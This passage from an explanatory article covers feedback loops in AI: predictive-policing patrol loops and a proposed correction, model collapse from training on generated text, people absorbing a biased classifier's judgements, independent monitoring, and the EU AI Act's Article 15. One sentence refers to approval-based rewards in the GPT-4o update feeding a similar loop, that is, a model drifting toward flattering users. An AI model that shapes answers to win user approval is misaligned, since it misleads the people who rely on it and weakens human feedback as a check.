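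Patrols become concentrated in one area faster when crime rates differ more. Ensign and colleagues also simulated two areas of Oakland, California, with estimated drug-crime rates of 3.69 and 2.82 a day, using a program that gradually gave less weight to old records. Within 1,000 simulated days, it was moving towards sending every patrol to the first area, whose correct share was 56.7%. Reports from residents reduce the problem because they don't depend on patrols. If residents' reports and crimes discovered by patrols have equal weight and both reflect true crime, the researchers' formula gives the first area about 60% of patrols, which is much closer to the correct share but still too high.

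### Correcting the policing loop

The proposed correction discards more records from places that get more patrols. After discovering a crime, the program draws a second ball and adds a new one only if the two drawn balls differ in colour. A discovery in A therefore counts with a probability equal to B's current share of the balls, and a discovery in B with a probability equal to A's.

Suppose the program makes 1,000 patrols, 600 in A and 400 in B, and officers discover crimes on 10% of visits to each. They find 60 crimes in A and 40 in B. The program keeps 40% of A's records and 60% of B's, which leaves 24 from each. If the rate in B were 11%, it would keep 26.4 of B's records on average, and 24 to 26.4 matches the 10-to-11 ratio of the crime rates. Over time, the new records outweigh the old ones, and the division of patrols approaches the ratio of the crime rates.

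In simulations with PredPol, a commercial policing program, this filter kept predictions near the correct ratio, though they remained noisy. The filter changed only the records the program received, not the program itself.

The correction accounts for how often officers visit each area, but not for differences in what they do there. If officers record 15% of visits to A as crimes and 10% of visits to B, although the true rates are equal, the corrected program will still send 60% of patrols to A. Ensign and colleagues assume that discoveries and reports match true crime, and warn that their solution may fail otherwise.

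### Models that learn from their own outputs

A similar loop arises when developers train new models on text that older models wrote. Suppose one document in 100 mentions a rare disease. A model learns this proportion and writes 100 new documents, which become the only training data for the next model. The chance that none of them mentions the disease is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. If none does, no later model can learn about the disease from this data.

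Shumailov and colleagues demonstrated this kind of loss, which they call model collapse, in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (2024). They repeatedly fine-tuned a small language model on text generated by the previous version. Rare content disappeared first, and later versions produced increasingly distorted text. By the ninth generation, a passage that began with medieval architecture had become a list of jackrabbits. When the researchers kept 10% of the original data in each round, the decline was much smaller.

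*Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (Gerstgrasser et al., 2024) argues that replacing the old data is unrealistic, because developers usually add generated text to what they already have. In its experiments, adding data avoided collapse, while replacing it made each generation worse. The paper also proves, for a simple statistical model, that the error stays below a fixed limit if the data accumulates. In the example above, keeping the original 100 documents ensures that at least one always mentions the disease.

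*Strong Model Collapse* (Dohmatob et al., 2024) is less reassuring. It shows that, in the paper's mathematical setting, even a small fixed proportion of generated data can stop a model from improving as its training set grows. Both results can hold, since an error can stay below a limit and still be larger than it would be with clean data.

Original data also preserves its own mistakes, such as the claim that sugar makes children hyperactive.

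A model's outputs can still be useful training data if an external check determines which methods are kept. In the Anthropic study, 74% of the agents' methods trained a model partly on its own outputs, without a stronger model to copy. The loop worked because separate tests measured the result. Without such a check, training a model to be more consistent can strengthen its existing faults. Chen and colleagues cite Africa and Mani (2026) for this risk.

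### People and biased AI

People can be part of the loop too. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, Glickman and Sharot (2024) briefly showed participants groups of faces and asked whether the faces looked more happy or more sad on average. The groups were balanced, but participants chose "sad" about 53% of the time. An image-recognition program trained on their answers chose "sad" about 65% of the time.

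If a program always gave the more common label, as in the wolf example, it would call every ambiguous picture sad. Real programs can distinguish some of the pictures, so the effect is smaller.

New participants then made their own judgements and saw the program's, and over time their judgements also shifted towards "sad". Interacting with other people did not produce the same growth in bias. In another task, an accurate program improved people's judgements, so the harm came from the program's bias and not simply from using AI.

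These were short laboratory tasks, so they don't show how long such changes last or how large they are in the workplace. But they show that human feedback may stop being an independent check once people have learned from the system they are judging. A developer who trained the next program on the new participants' answers would start from a larger bias. Rewards based on user approval, as in the GPT-4o update, can create a similar loop.

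### What to measure after release

Comparing a system's predictions with the data it helps to collect can make a biased system look accurate. In the urn with equal crime rates, the program predicts that A will have 60% of recorded crime and sends 60% of patrols there. As a result, 60% of the crimes officers record are in A, so the prediction matches the records every month.

Monitoring needs some evidence collected independently of the system's choices. A police force could assign some patrols at random and compare discovery rates per visit. If the records suggest rates of 15% in district A and 10% in district B, about 700 random patrols in each would usually be enough to detect a difference that large. Distinguishing 10% from 11% would take almost 15,000 in each. Officers would also have to record crimes in the same way in both districts, or the random patrols would repeat any recording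 bias.

Other systems need different comparisons. A lender could approve a small random sample of applicants it would normally reject, although it would lose money on those who don't repay. A hospital could ask doctors to judge some cases before they see the model's advice, then compare those judgements with later test results. Developers who retrain on new data also need to record which examples came from a model or from people who had seen its answers. Results for separate groups matter in each case too, as they did for the white wolves.

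The EU's AI Act classes many AI systems used in recruitment, education and medical devices as high-risk. Article 15 requires high-risk systems to be suitably accurate, robust and secure, and to perform consistently in those respects throughout their life. A system that repeats the same wrong answer would not meet this standard merely by being consistent.

The article also covers high-risk systems that continue to learn after release. Developers must eliminate, or reduce as far as possible, the risk of "possibly biased outputs influencing input for future operations", and address any such feedback loops with appropriate safeguards. The article does not prescribe a particular test or correction. It also seems not to cover models with fixed weights, since they do not continue to learn, even if their outputs later become training data for another model.

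These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start in August 2026 for most high-risk uses, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect in July 2026 and delayed them. Article 15 will apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses that the Act lists, such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules, such as medical devices.
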